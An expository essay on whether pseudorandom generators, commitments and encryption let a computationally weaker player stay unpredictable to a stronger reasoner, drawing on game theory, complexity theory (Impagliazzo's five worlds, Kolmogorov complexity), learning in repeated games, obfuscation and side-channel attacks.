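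Game theory already describes hidden choices with *information sets*, which are groups of positions that a player cannot tell apart. Suppose Odd seals heads or tails in an envelope, Even makes a call, and Odd then opens or destroys the envelope. Odd wins 1 by opening it to show a choice that differs from Even's call, and loses 1 otherwise. When Even makes the call, "heads in the envelope" and "tails in the envelope" are in the same information set.

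Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2015), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, replace the envelope with a commitment. The commitment is perfectly binding, meaning that each message fits only one choice, so an Even with exponential time can work out Odd's choice from the message. The two positions are therefore formally no longer in the same information set, but an efficient Even still cannot use the difference, provided that Odd committed with enough randomness.

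They define when a sequence of games played with cryptography represents a simpler game played with envelopes. They then prove that positions in the same information set of the envelope game must correspond to computationally indistinguishable positions in the cryptographic one. If Even could tell these positions apart, it could call heads more often when Odd had committed to heads. No strategy in the envelope game can do that, so the cryptographic game would not represent the envelope game. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of the envelope game has a matching computational Nash equilibrium in the cryptographic game. A designer can therefore work out the strategy in the envelope game and check the cryptography separately.

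Computational Nash equilibrium does not rule out *empty threats*, which are threats a player would not want to carry out. Game theorists usually exclude these by requiring players' strategies to be in equilibrium from every position, including those the players never expect to reach. Gradwohl and colleagues explain why this requirement is too demanding for cryptographic games. Once Alice has sent f(x), there is always some program with x already written into it that would beat Bob's random guess, so the equilibrium fails even if nobody knows how to find that program.

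Requiring equilibrium only from almost all the positions that the players are likely to reach would still allow empty threats. Suppose Alice and Bob each gain 2 if both send the message 0, and each lose 2 if only one does. Otherwise the original rules apply. If both plan to choose at random from the other messages, their plans meet this weaker requirement, because Alice never sends 0 and so Bob never has to respond to it. But if Alice did send 0, Bob would want to answer with 0 and gain 2. His plan to ignore her message is therefore an empty threat, and Alice should expect this and send 0.

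Gradwohl and colleagues propose a *threat-free* equilibrium, which rules out cases where one player could profit by deviating because the other would then abandon a threat. They show that Blum's telephone coin flip can meet this standard. Their definition covers two players, and they leave open its extension to general games with simultaneous moves.

Odd can rely on the 2ne limit without any of these definitions, because the limit applies to every strategy that Even has the resources to run, whether or not Even is rational. The definitions matter in games where players depend on threats.

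### A punishment that the deviator cannot foresee

When players' interests are not completely opposed, they may not need to be unpredictable in most rounds. Hubáček and colleagues give an example in which two players earn 3 each per round by cooperating. A player who betrays the other earns 6 in that round, but the other can then hold the betrayer to at most −3 in each later round. The players can cooperate in every round but the last and then play matching pennies, which takes one coin flip each. Their earlier moves are completely predictable, but neither can gain by exploiting this, because a betrayer earns an extra 3 and then loses at least that much.

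This is an instance of the *folk theorem*. In an endlessly repeated game, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax value by threatening to hold anyone who deviates down to that value. With three or more players, how severely the others can punish a deviator depends on whether they can coordinate in secret.

Suppose Ann and Ben want to punish Cal. Ann and Ben each show heads or tails while Cal calls one or the other. Cal loses 1 if they both show the face he didn't call, and nothing otherwise. If Ann and Ben flip separate coins, Cal loses a quarter of the time, and no other choice of separate odds guarantees more. If they share one hidden coin flip, he loses half the time, but if he can predict that flip, he never loses.

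Gossner (1998), in *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, used cryptography to let players who can communicate only in public coordinate this way. He modelled the players as polynomial-time machines and assumed the existence of trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key. Under these assumptions he proved a folk theorem in which players can threaten the harsher, coordinated punishment.

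Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that, without secret coordination, finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is PPAD-hard. PPAD problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general. They also proved that it is NP-hard to compute, even approximately, how low two players can hold a third player's payoff when they randomize separately.

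Their main proof adds a "kibitzer" to an ordinary two-player game. The kibitzer names a player and a move that player should have made instead. If the move would have earned the player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. The two players can hold the kibitzer to a payoff of 0 only by playing an equilibrium of their own game, so to punish the kibitzer they would have to solve the hard problem of finding one.

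Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, avoid this difficulty by changing two assumptions. They restrict everyone to polynomial time, whereas Borgs and colleagues consider deviations of any complexity. They also let players remember earlier calculations, which Borgs and colleagues do not, so players can store secret keys. Players who share a secret can also use a joint punishment, and linear programming can find the best one efficiently.

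The players have no private channel, or any way to communicate except through their moves in the game. Their strategy has three phases:

1. Everyone follows a fixed, public sequence of moves, chosen to give good average payoffs.
2. If Cal deviates, the other players set up a secret. Each creates a public key for encryption and a private key for decryption, and spells out the public key in moves, with some moves standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One of them, say Ann, then picks a random seed, encrypts it with Ben's public key, and spells out the result in the same way.
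3. Ann and Ben use the seed as the key to a pseudorandom function. In each round they apply it to the round number, and the output determines both of their moves.

Cal sees every move, including the encrypted seed, but if he is limited to efficient computation, he gains only a negligible amount above his minimax value during the third phase. The proof is a hybrid argument that starts with a game in which Ann and Ben share truly random bits and the encrypted message contains only zeros. Replacing the random bits with the output of the pseudorandom function cannot noticeably help Cal, since a noticeable gain would provide a way to distinguish that output from random bits. Replacing the zeros with the real seed cannot noticeably help him either, since the gain would then provide a way to break the encryption.

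Cal can still profit while the others are exchanging keys, so the punishment deters him only if he cares enough about later rounds. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* shows that if the players are patient enough, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium of this kind. The limit on how much a player can gain by deviating can be set to one over any chosen polynomial.

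Punishing Cal forever may also hurt Ann and Ben, which would make it an empty threat. The paper therefore gives a second version, in which punishments end after a limited time and the players regularly replace their encryption keys. For every public key there is some program that already contains the matching private key, and replacing the keys limits how much such a program could gain.

### When one player's budget is far larger

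The 2ne limit still holds when Even's polynomial budget is far larger than Odd's, as long as e is the largest advantage of any test that uses about as much computation as Even's strategy. Odd only has to run the generator, and the proof doesn't require Odd to simulate Even or understand its strategy.

Computational Nash equilibria are similarly robust. Suppose a pair of strategies is in equilibrium when both players may use any polynomial amount of time. It is still in equilibrium when one player is limited to less time, provided that player can still run its own strategy, because the limit only removes possible deviations.

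For a seed of fixed length, however, e grows with Even's computing power. Suppose the only way to attack a 128-bit seed is to guess it, and Even has time to try 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. It finds the seed with probability 2⁻²⁸ and can then win almost all of 2²⁰ rounds, so its expected gain is about 2⁻⁸, or 1/256 of a coin. With e equal to 2⁻²⁸, the limit 2ne is 2⁻⁷, about twice this gain. The number of rounds matters because once Even finds the seed, it can use it in every remaining round. If Odd had enough random bits to switch to an independent seed every 2¹⁰ rounds, the same total amount of guessing would gain Even about a thousandth as much.

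If one-way functions do not exist, Odd is at greater risk of being predicted when Even has much more computing power. The polynomial-time prediction algorithm might take n⁵⁰ steps against a procedure that Odd runs in n². Only an Even with a much larger budget than Odd's could run it.

A player with more computing power than its opponent can stay unpredictable with fewer random bits. Budinich and Fortnow consider a game of n rounds in which one player is limited to nᵏ steps for some fixed k, while the other can use a larger polynomial. The stronger player then needs only a constant multiple of log n random bits, and log n is about 20 for a million rounds. It uses these bits to seed a generator that takes more time to run than its opponent has. This requires a different hardness assumption, that some problem solvable in exponential time cannot be solved by circuits much smaller than exponential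 size.

The weaker player cannot copy this method because it cannot run a generator for longer than its opponent can compute. It needs a generator that takes little computation to run but whose output a much more powerful opponent still cannot tell from random. One-way functions provide such a generator. Budinich and Fortnow prove that the two methods together give a near-equilibrium, so each player can keep its moves unpredictable to the other despite their unequal computing power.

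Ann and Ben's punishment also works against a Cal with a much larger polynomial budget, if both the encryption and the pseudorandom function withstand him. But this requires a stronger assumption than Odd needs, because cryptographers do not know how to build public-key encryption from an arbitrary one-way function. Cal can also record the encrypted seed and keep trying to decrypt it for as long as Ann and Ben use the seed. Ann and Ben could avoid public-key encryption by agreeing on a seed privately before the game. They would then need only one-way functions, as Odd does, but Cal could still learn the seed if either of them told him.

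## View two: a better reasoner may solve the problem thought hard

All the guarantees so far are conditional. Odd's coins are unpredictable if no efficient algorithm breaks the generator, but nobody has proved that any generator meets this condition. People have only looked for such algorithms and not found them. On the second view, the protection lasts until someone finds one, and a much better reasoner is the opponent most likely to do so.

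More hardware is a milder threat than a better algorithm, because Odd can offset it with a longer seed. A longer seed helps much less against an algorithm that takes n³ steps, where n is the seed's length, because doubling the length only multiplies the opponent's work by eight.

### Impossible or only unknown

Cryptographers often say that no efficient attack exists when they mean that nobody knows one. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, explains the difference with hash functions such as SHA-1, which turns messages of almost any length into 160 bits. There are more messages than outputs, so at least two messages must share an output, which is called a collision. There is therefore a short program that prints two such messages almost instantly. People could rely on SHA-1 only because nobody knew which messages to write into the program. In 2017, researchers at Google and the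 Dutch institute CWI published a pair.

A player can commit to heads or tails by publishing the hash of a message that contains the choice and some random characters. The commitment isn't binding if the player knows two messages with the same hash, one beginning "heads" and the other "tails". A weak receiver who accepts such a commitment from a far stronger sender is betting that the sender doesn't know such a pair, just as no human does.

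Rogaway's remedy is for cryptographers to give an explicit procedure that turns any successful attack on a protocol into a collision. Proving only that an attack implies the existence of an efficient way to find collisions is useless, because one exists anyway. In the strongest version of Rogaway's approach, the procedure only has to run the attack, so it works even if the attack is a sealed device or a talent in somebody's head. Anyone who can break the protocol can then also find collisions.

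The same reasoning covers an AI whose methods no human understands, but it shows only that an AI able to break the protocol could also find collisions. The failures of the best human cryptanalysts can reassure Odd about human attackers. They are much weaker evidence about an opponent who knows more mathematics, because people can miss short solutions for a long time. Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception, had troubled number theorists for decades. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that an OpenAI model proved in October 2026 that they do not exist, in only eight pages, and that Ben Green of Oxford then cut the proof to five.

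Odd's generator is better protected than a fixed hash function because Odd picks a new secret seed for each game, so an opponent cannot write the answer into a program beforehand. The opponent needs a method that works for a good share of seeds, and there may be no efficient one.

### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) sorts the possible answers into five worlds, one of which is ours. It compares them through a contest in which Professor Grouse tries to humiliate his pupil, the young Gauss, with a problem Gauss can't solve, but Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards. Odd is in much the same position, knowing the seed and wanting to stop a cleverer opponent from working it out.

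In *Algorithmica*, P equals NP or something close to it holds. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse could check, and Even can work out Odd's seed from past moves. Odd gains nothing by keeping the procedure secret, because Even can look for the simplest program that would have behaved as Odd did. Only physical secrets, such as a hidden coin flip or a one-time pad, protect Odd.

In *Heuristica*, hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day, and a year to find one he couldn't solve in a month. Odd has to produce moves quickly, so a stronger opponent can predict them. Impagliazzo adds that attackers are usually willing to spend far more effort than the people they attack.

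In *Pessiland*, Grouse can easily produce problems that are hard for Gauss, but he can't produce them together with their answers. Suppose he had a procedure that used random bits to generate both. Computing the problem from the bits would be easy, and without one-way functions, reversing that computation would be easy too. Gauss could recover bits that lead to the same problem and use them to generate an answer. Grouse can therefore stump Gauss only with problems he can't solve himself. Such problems don't help Odd, who has to know the seed to play.

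In *Minicrypt*, one-way functions exist, but two strangers can't agree on a secret in public. Grouse can now choose x, announce f(x) and challenge Gauss to find an input that gives this output. Odd can use pseudorandom generators and commitments. But Ann and Ben, who wanted to punish Cal with coordinated moves, need to have agreed on their seed in private before the game.

In *Cryptomania*, strangers can agree on a secret in public. Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk in front of the whole class and settle on a problem they can both answer but Gauss can't. Ann and Ben can likewise set up their seed while Cal watches.

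A weak player can therefore hide computed choices in Minicrypt and Cryptomania, but not in the other three worlds. Impagliazzo judged Cryptomania the closest to reality because nobody was known to have broken RSA. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, an October 2026 survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, confirms that nobody has yet settled which world we live in.

Impagliazzo assumes that the inhabitants of each world know every algorithm that exists there. If we drop this assumption, we might live in Algorithmica without knowing it. The second view's main worry is that Odd would then keep trusting a generator that Even had already learned to break.

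A statistically hiding commitment made with truly random bits would still conceal Odd's choice, because Even's secret algorithm could help only a sender who wanted to cheat.

### Key exchange could fail on its own

A mathematical advance could also break some methods and leave others secure. Impagliazzo and Rudich (1990), in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations*, gave strong evidence that agreeing on a secret in public requires more than a one-way function. They imagine that Alice, Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, can all consult a black box that applies a random permutation to strings of bits. Nobody can reverse the permutation by any better method than trying inputs. Impagliazzo and Rudich prove that, if P equals NP, Eve can still break every method Alice and Bob could use to agree on a secret. So anyone who proved such a method secure, using an arbitrary one-way permutation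 only as a black box, would also have proved that P differs from NP.

The argument is simplest without the box. Many private calculations by Alice would fit the conversation Eve overhears. If P equals NP, Eve can efficiently pick one of them at random. Given the conversation, Alice's real calculation is also a random pick from the same collection, so the secret Eve computes from her pick matches Bob's exactly as often as Alice's does.

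Alice and Bob might both get an answer from the box that Eve lacks. But they talk only in public, so they have no private way to choose the same question. Impagliazzo and Rudich show that Eve can find the questions they both asked by asking the box a polynomial number of her own.

In this imagined setting, pseudorandom generators, signatures, coin flipping by telephone and commitments still work, including commitments that hold against a strong sender or a strong receiver. Secret-key agreement and electronic voting schemes do not work. The result does not rule out a construction that uses the inner workings of the one-way function. Impagliazzo and Rudich mention an identification scheme that uses them, which was the only general construction of this kind they knew of.

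The history of public-key schemes also suggests that they are more exposed. In 1995 all known secure public-key systems relied on factoring, discrete logarithms or close relatives of these problems, and Impagliazzo called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". People trusted these problems because more than twenty years of intense research had produced no good way to solve them. But Impagliazzo pointed out that the same research had greatly improved the algorithms, so nobody could be sure that a key length chosen then would still be safe twenty years later. A large quantum computer would break systems based on factoring or discrete logarithms. Cryptographers have since built public-key systems on lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions.

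An advance against all of these problems could expose the seed that Ann and Ben exchanged in public, but Odd could still use a generator built from a different one-way function. If there were no one-way functions, however, secure key exchange would also be impossible, because any secure way of agreeing on a secret in public provides a one-way function.

### Universal extrapolation

The predictor that samples seeds has to know Odd's procedure. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, proved that without one-way functions, a predictor could almost always estimate the probabilities of the next move without knowing the procedure. It would need only a limit on how long the unknown process runs. They call this ability *universal extrapolation*.

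The idea comes from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Imagine feeding random bits to a general-purpose computer as a program. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the sequence x. Each extra bit halves the chance of hitting on a particular program, so sequences with short explanations receive more weight. After seeing x, the predictor estimates the chance of heads as

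M(x followed by heads) / M(x)

If the sequence comes from a program with no randomness, the predictor makes no more mistakes than the program has bits. But no algorithm can compute M. Limiting the programs to T steps makes the weights computable, but checking every program takes exponential time.

Without one-way functions, the predictor has a shortcut for estimating the weight of x. Suppose the true weight is 2⁻⁴⁰, so about one random program in 2⁴⁰ produces x. A random collection of far fewer than 2⁴⁰ programs will probably contain none that produce x, while a much larger one almost certainly will. The predictor describes each collection with a short formula, so it can easily compute a program's output from the program's position in the collection. If every such function is also easy to reverse, the predictor can find a program that produces x without checking each one. It tries collections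 of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and notes the first size that works. Impagliazzo and Levin prove that the exponent of this size is within 3 of the right answer for at least two-thirds of the random formulas. With more work, the predictor can make the estimate as accurate as it likes.

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) uses a more recent definition. The predictor sees the output of an efficient process and has to sample random bits that could have produced it, each with nearly the right probability. It can then run the process forward from those bits to see what comes next.

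The converse is also true. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, and no efficient predictor can learn anything useful about them. Either cryptography or universal extrapolation is therefore possible, but not both. Impagliazzo and Levin add that which one is possible could depend on input length, because a function might be easy to invert at some lengths and hard at others. Odd might then be safe only with certain key lengths.

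### The shortest explanation of a string

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) reduced the question to a single natural problem. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* Kᵗ(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. A string of a million heads has a very short program, but most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself.

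Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The theorem holds for any polynomial time limit t(n) that is at least slightly larger than n, such as 1.1n.

A way of computing Kᵗ would threaten Odd. Suppose Odd stretches 256 random bits into a million moves. The seed and the generator's code together form a program that produces those moves and is far shorter than a million bits. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program that short, so an algorithm that always computed Kᵗ correctly would distinguish Odd's moves from coin flips.

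However, an algorithm could be right about most strings and still fail on the generator's outputs, because these are a tiny fraction of all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves almost all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that a sufficiently accurate algorithm can't be wrong about too many of them.

For the other direction, they define a function whose input is a program and a length. The function cuts the program to that length, runs it for t(n) steps, and outputs the length and the result. Anyone who could invert this function could take a string, try the lengths 1, 2, 3 and up, and stop at the first one for which some program outputs the string. That length is the string's Kᵗ. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function must be hard to invert, at least for some of its outputs, and a standard construction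 turns it into a full one-way function.

Odd's safety thus depends on whether an efficient algorithm can recognise that a random-looking string has a short explanation. This makes the second view more worrying, because one would expect a better reasoner to be good at finding hidden patterns. But predicting well in general doesn't show that cryptography is failing. Goldberg and colleagues explain that secure cryptography rules out any efficient method that can learn every small logic circuit, even if the method only has to predict slightly better than chance on average. Machine learning works well on many practical problems, but it isn't known to have this general ability, and Goldberg and colleagues note that the algorithms in use are not known to break standard cryptographic assumptions.

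### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still a major unsolved question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Most researchers believe that P differs from NP. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt to solve it that began on 22 November, in which AI agents submit every claim to the proof checker Lean. After about twenty hours, 117 agents had produced 457 checked lemmas, or intermediate results. Maier judged that none of this brought an answer closer.

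Mathematicians have proved that several families of methods cannot settle whether P equals NP. 凤凰网 lists three such barriers, from 1975, 1994 and 2008. The 1994 barrier is that most known ways of proving that a problem has no small circuits would also provide a test that breaks pseudorandom generators. If sound generators exist, those methods can't prove that P differs from NP, so the hardness that would protect Odd also makes it harder to prove that Odd is safe. Lance Fortnow, who also worked on matching pennies with Budinich, reportedly said in June 2026 that there was no viable approach to the problem.

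The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman took the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros as a strong hint that P differs from NP, because it is easy to check and was very hard to find. But it was hard for human mathematicians to find, and an AI did find it, so the example is weak evidence about the limits of all efficient algorithms.

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of discoveries too dangerous to publish. Rumours are poor evidence of such discoveries, but anyone who found a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, might well keep it quiet, so the lack of an announcement is not strong evidence that nobody has found one.

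A proof that P differs from NP would not make Odd safe, because it would rule out Algorithmica but not Heuristica or Pessiland, where Odd's seed is exposed. P differs from NP if even rare cases of some problem in NP are hard for every efficient algorithm. Odd needs randomly chosen cases to be hard, and also needs to know their answers. Impagliazzo and Levin point out that researchers who first hoped to base cryptography on NP-complete problems overlooked the difference between rare and typical cases. By the time they wrote, researchers had found algorithms that solve many of these problems quickly on average.

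### The first view's reply

Someone who holds the first view can accept all this and still think that Odd's position is good. If Odd's generator comes with an explicit reduction, every successful way of predicting its output yields a way to solve the underlying problem. Insight into Odd's character or past games helps Even only if it helps solve that problem. The danger therefore lies in a few problems that many experts have studied for decades, rather than in every game and every trick a clever opponent might try. However, one discovery could expose everyone who relies on the same problem, though Odd can hedge by combining generators.

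The first view's other reply is that no amount of ability can find an algorithm that doesn't exist. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that an efficient attack on Odd's generator exists, and human cryptanalysts would have a one in ten chance of finding it if it did. The risk from human opponents is then 0.4 percent. A perfect mathematician would raise the risk to 4 percent, and greater intelligence could not raise it further. The 4 percent is the least reliable part of this argument, because people estimate it largely from their own failure to find an attack.

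If one-way functions exist, Odd could in principle use one without knowing which of the ordinary candidates is sound. Leonid Levin constructed a *universal one-way function*, which is one-way if any function is. As Liu and Pass outline, it treats the first part of its input as a short program and runs that program on the rest. If some program computes a one-way function, a random input of length n selects it with probability about 1/n, which is often enough to make the whole function hard to invert on a noticeable fraction of inputs. Cryptographers can strengthen this into a full one-way function and build a generator from it. The construction is far too inefficient for practical use. In Minicrypt or Cryptomania, the generator would defeat every efficient predictor given a long enough seed, but nobody knows how long the seed would have to be.

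## View three: hiding random bits does not hide a strategy

On the third view, the cryptographic guarantees are sound but cover only the last step of a decision, the draw from a set of probabilities. Much of what makes a player predictable is settled before that step. Suppose the second view's worry is unfounded and no efficient algorithm can predict the output of Odd's generator. Even may still know what Odd wants, which moves Odd can risk, and how often Odd has made each of them before.

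### What an encrypted message leaves unchanged

Cryptographers use the name *semantic security* for the standard of secrecy that Goldwasser and Micali set for encryption. Let m be the message, E(m) its encryption, f(m) some fact about the message that the opponent wants to know, and h everything the opponent has learned about m from other sources. For every efficient algorithm A that sees the encryption, there must be an efficient algorithm A′ that does not see it and does almost as well:

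Pr[A(E(m), h) = f(m)] ≤ Pr[A′(h) = f(m)] + a negligible amount

h appears on both sides, so the definition limits what the encryption adds to h, but not how much h already reveals. An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982), states more simply that an opponent who sees the encryption cannot obtain any information about the message. The later wording makes clear that an opponent keeps any information they already had.

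*Semantic Security*, a page of notes from Stony Brook University's mathematics department, points out that a property is easy to predict if it is the same for almost all messages. If a general orders an advance on 99 days out of 100, someone who always guesses "advance" will be right 99 percent of the time without intercepting anything. Ordinary encryption also leaves a message's length visible. "Advance" and "retreat" both have seven letters, but "hold" has four, so an eavesdropper could recognise an order to hold unless the sender pads every order to the same length.

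Capabilities and incentives are part of h too. If satellite photographs show that the army has no fuel, the enemy can rule out an advance even if the army has encrypted the order.

### A hidden draw from the wrong mixture

Each day, an evader takes one of two roads, Left or Right, and a pursuer can guard only one of them. The evader earns 3 for taking Left uncaught, 1 for taking Right uncaught and 0 if caught. The pursuer wants to minimize the evader's earnings.

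Let p be the probability that the evader goes Left. If the pursuer guards Left, the evader gets through only by going Right and earns 1 − p on average. If the pursuer guards Right, the evader earns 3p on average. The evader is guaranteed only the smaller of these amounts, which is largest when 1 − p = 3p. The best p is therefore 1/4, which guarantees an average of 0.75.

| Chance of going Left | Average if the pursuer guards Left | Average if the pursuer guards Right | Secured average |
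|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |

A pursuer who could predict every draw would hold the evader to 0 whichever of these mixtures the evader used, so hiding the draws is worth 0.75 a day to an evader who mixes correctly. An evader who flips a fair coin earns only 0.5 once the pursuer works out that the odds are even. The pursuer never learns how the coin fell, so a better random number generator would not recover the missing 0.25.

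The pursuer can detect that the evader is using a fair coin just by counting. Over 100 days, a fair coin sends the evader Left about 50 times, give or take 5, while the correct mixture does so about 25 times, give or take 4. The pursuer doesn't need a precise estimate of p, because guarding Left is better whenever p is above 1/4.

A correct mixture also reveals something about the evader's goals. If the prizes are a for Left and b for Right, the best p is b/(a + b). A pursuer who assumes that the evader plays well, and who sees it go Left a quarter of the time, can infer that Left is worth three times as much as Right. This doesn't hurt the evader in this game, since it still secures 0.75 from a pursuer who knows both the prizes and the mixture. But the inference might help the pursuer decide where to build a permanent wall.

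The third view therefore matters little against a player who knows the payoffs of a zero-sum game and can calculate the minimax mixture. Linear programming finds that mixture efficiently if the list of moves is short enough to write down. Players in real conflicts rarely have a list of moves and payoffs, and the better reasoner may understand both more accurately than its opponent.

### Learning a strategy by playing against it

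If Odd's moves depend on earlier rounds, Even can do more than count. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, study opponents that are *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the other player's move determines the next state. They prove that Even can learn to win every round of matching pennies against any such machine. Learning takes a number of rounds polynomial in n, the number of states.

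Even's method works without a complete map of the machine:

1. Even plays a fixed test sequence and uses the machine's responses to guess its state.
2. For each set of responses, Even builds up a string of winning moves, one move at a time.
3. If a string that used to win now loses, two different states must have given the same responses to the test. Even adds the string to the test sequence, which then tells these two states apart. There are only n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states, so Even has to do this at most that many times.
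4. Once a winning string reaches n² + 3n moves, the machine must have been going around a cycle. Even finds the cycle and repeats the winning moves for it indefinitely.

If Even doesn't know n, it can start by assuming that n is 2 and double the number whenever the method fails.

Simple machines can hide more in games where they can reward the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that betrays the other player until that player makes a particular sequence of moves, which works like a password. A machine with a 20-move password needs only 21 states, but for any search method, some password of that length takes about a million rounds to find. Even can watch such a machine for a long time and still not know how it would respond to a sequence Even has never tried.

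Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, study opponents that choose each move by applying a rule to the last ℓ rounds. For some simple kinds of rule, Even can also learn to influence Odd. In a game they call "contract", Even earns 1 only if both players sign. Suppose Odd signs only if, at one of several secret intervals in the past, Odd signed and Even did not. If Even always signs, Odd soon stops signing. Freund and colleagues give an efficient method that alternates between not signing, so that Odd will sign later, and signing to earn 1 when Odd does. It earns at least half of the best possible amount.

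They also explain why such learning should fail if Odd can run any polynomial-size circuit on the recent history. Odd can then compute a pseudorandom function of that history, and Even should not expect to learn to predict the result efficiently.

If Odd looks back only ten rounds, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible histories, and Even can record Odd's response to each one as it comes up. Odd therefore needs to include the round number in the function's input. The round number also makes Fortnow and Whang's method useless, because a program with a 64-bit round counter can pass through 2⁶⁴ states, and the method takes a number of rounds polynomial in the number of states, which is more than any real game would last.

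An Even player with unlimited time can still win, as it can against any short seed. Fortnow and Whang show that such a player can eventually win every round of matching pennies against any deterministic polynomial-time strategy by working through a list of all such strategies.

Almost any software agent has enough computing power for a pseudorandom strategy. An ordinary processor can run a standard cipher, which serves as a pseudorandom function in practice, in well under a microsecond. The greater drawback is the payoff a player gives up by randomizing. If the pursuer stays at home, an evader who goes Left a quarter of the time earns 1.5 a day on average, but would earn 3 by always going Left. Randomizing is worthwhile when a player expects to lose more from being exploited than it gives up by randomizing. Against an opponent who isn't watching or who learns poorly, it may do better to be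 predictable.

Some opponents do learn poorly. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), a language-model agent, like people, learned to beat rock-paper-scissors bots that followed simple patterns but failed against more complex ones. But that result describes one agent from 2025, and Odd would be unwise to assume that an opponent able to run Fortnow and Whang's method has the same weakness.

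### Opponents that hold a copy

Before an AI agent plays, an opponent with a copy of it can put the copy in the same situation 10,000 times and estimate the probability of each move to within about one percentage point. A pursuer could therefore discover before the first day of the game that the evader mixes half and half. The copy gives the pursuer no advantage if the evader mixes correctly, draws its seed after the copying, and keeps the seed secret.

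West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested language models at rock-paper-scissors under similar conditions. Their programmed opponent could see a model's probability for each move, but not the move itself, and always played the move that beats the most likely one. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after further training to follow instructions, in 500 ten-round games. For every 100 rounds, the larger original model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's instruction-trained version lost 50 more than it won. A player who chose uniformly at random would have broken even.

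The models also played the hider in hide-and-seek, where a player choosing uniformly at random would escape about 86 percent of the time. The original model escaped in 75.5 percent of rounds and the instruction-trained version in 31 percent. In both games the opponent gained this advantage without seeing any draw in advance.

The copied agent has no protection if the copy includes its seed and the agent adds no new randomness, because Even can run the copy on the current situation and read off the agent's next move. This could happen if someone saves an agent's entire memory, or if an operator starts two copies from the same saved state. The agent can recover by mixing enough fresh, secret random bits into its seed after the copying.

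Odd might instead try to make the copy unreadable. *Program obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Ideally, someone with the rewritten code would learn no more than someone who could only enter inputs and see outputs. In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for every program. Their counterexample is a program that contains two random strings, a and b, and a secret. If someone enters a, it returns b. If someone enters another program, it tests whether the entered program turns a into b, and reveals the secret if so. Someone who can only enter inputs and see outputs has practically no chance of guessing a or writing a program that passes the test. But anyone with the code, however scrambled, can enter that code as the input and get the secret.

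*Indistinguishability obfuscation* is a more modest goal. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to achieve this under hardness assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes, but their method is far too slow for a modern AI system.

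Such a method could partly hide an agent's motives. Suppose one agent is greedy and another is cautious, but their programs are the same size and they act identically in every situation. Even a stronger reasoner could not feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. The guarantee would no longer apply if their motives led them to act differently in any situation.

No obfuscation, not even an ideal sealed box, can hide the next move of a complete, working copy of the agent, because Even can run the copy. The agent has to leave something out, and the simplest choice is a seed that it draws later.

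### Leaks from the machine

The guarantees also assume that the opponent sees only the outputs of the computation. Suppose a program checks a guess at a 16-byte secret one byte at a time and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess if the first byte is correct. An attacker who can measure this delay needs at most 256 tries to find each byte, or 4,096 for the whole secret. Without the delay, the attacker might have to try up to 2¹²⁸ guesses. Programmers usually prevent this attack by making the check take the same time whatever the secret is.

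*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reviews attacks that use a device's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. In one, a neural network recovered a 128-bit key from a single power measurement of a device with built-in protections, while older statistical methods needed millions of measurements. Another recovered a key from emissions 25 metres away, using consumer hardware in a laboratory. Newer ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers leak in similar ways. These attacks require an instrument near the device, so they are little use to a distant opponent, who may still be able to measure response times.

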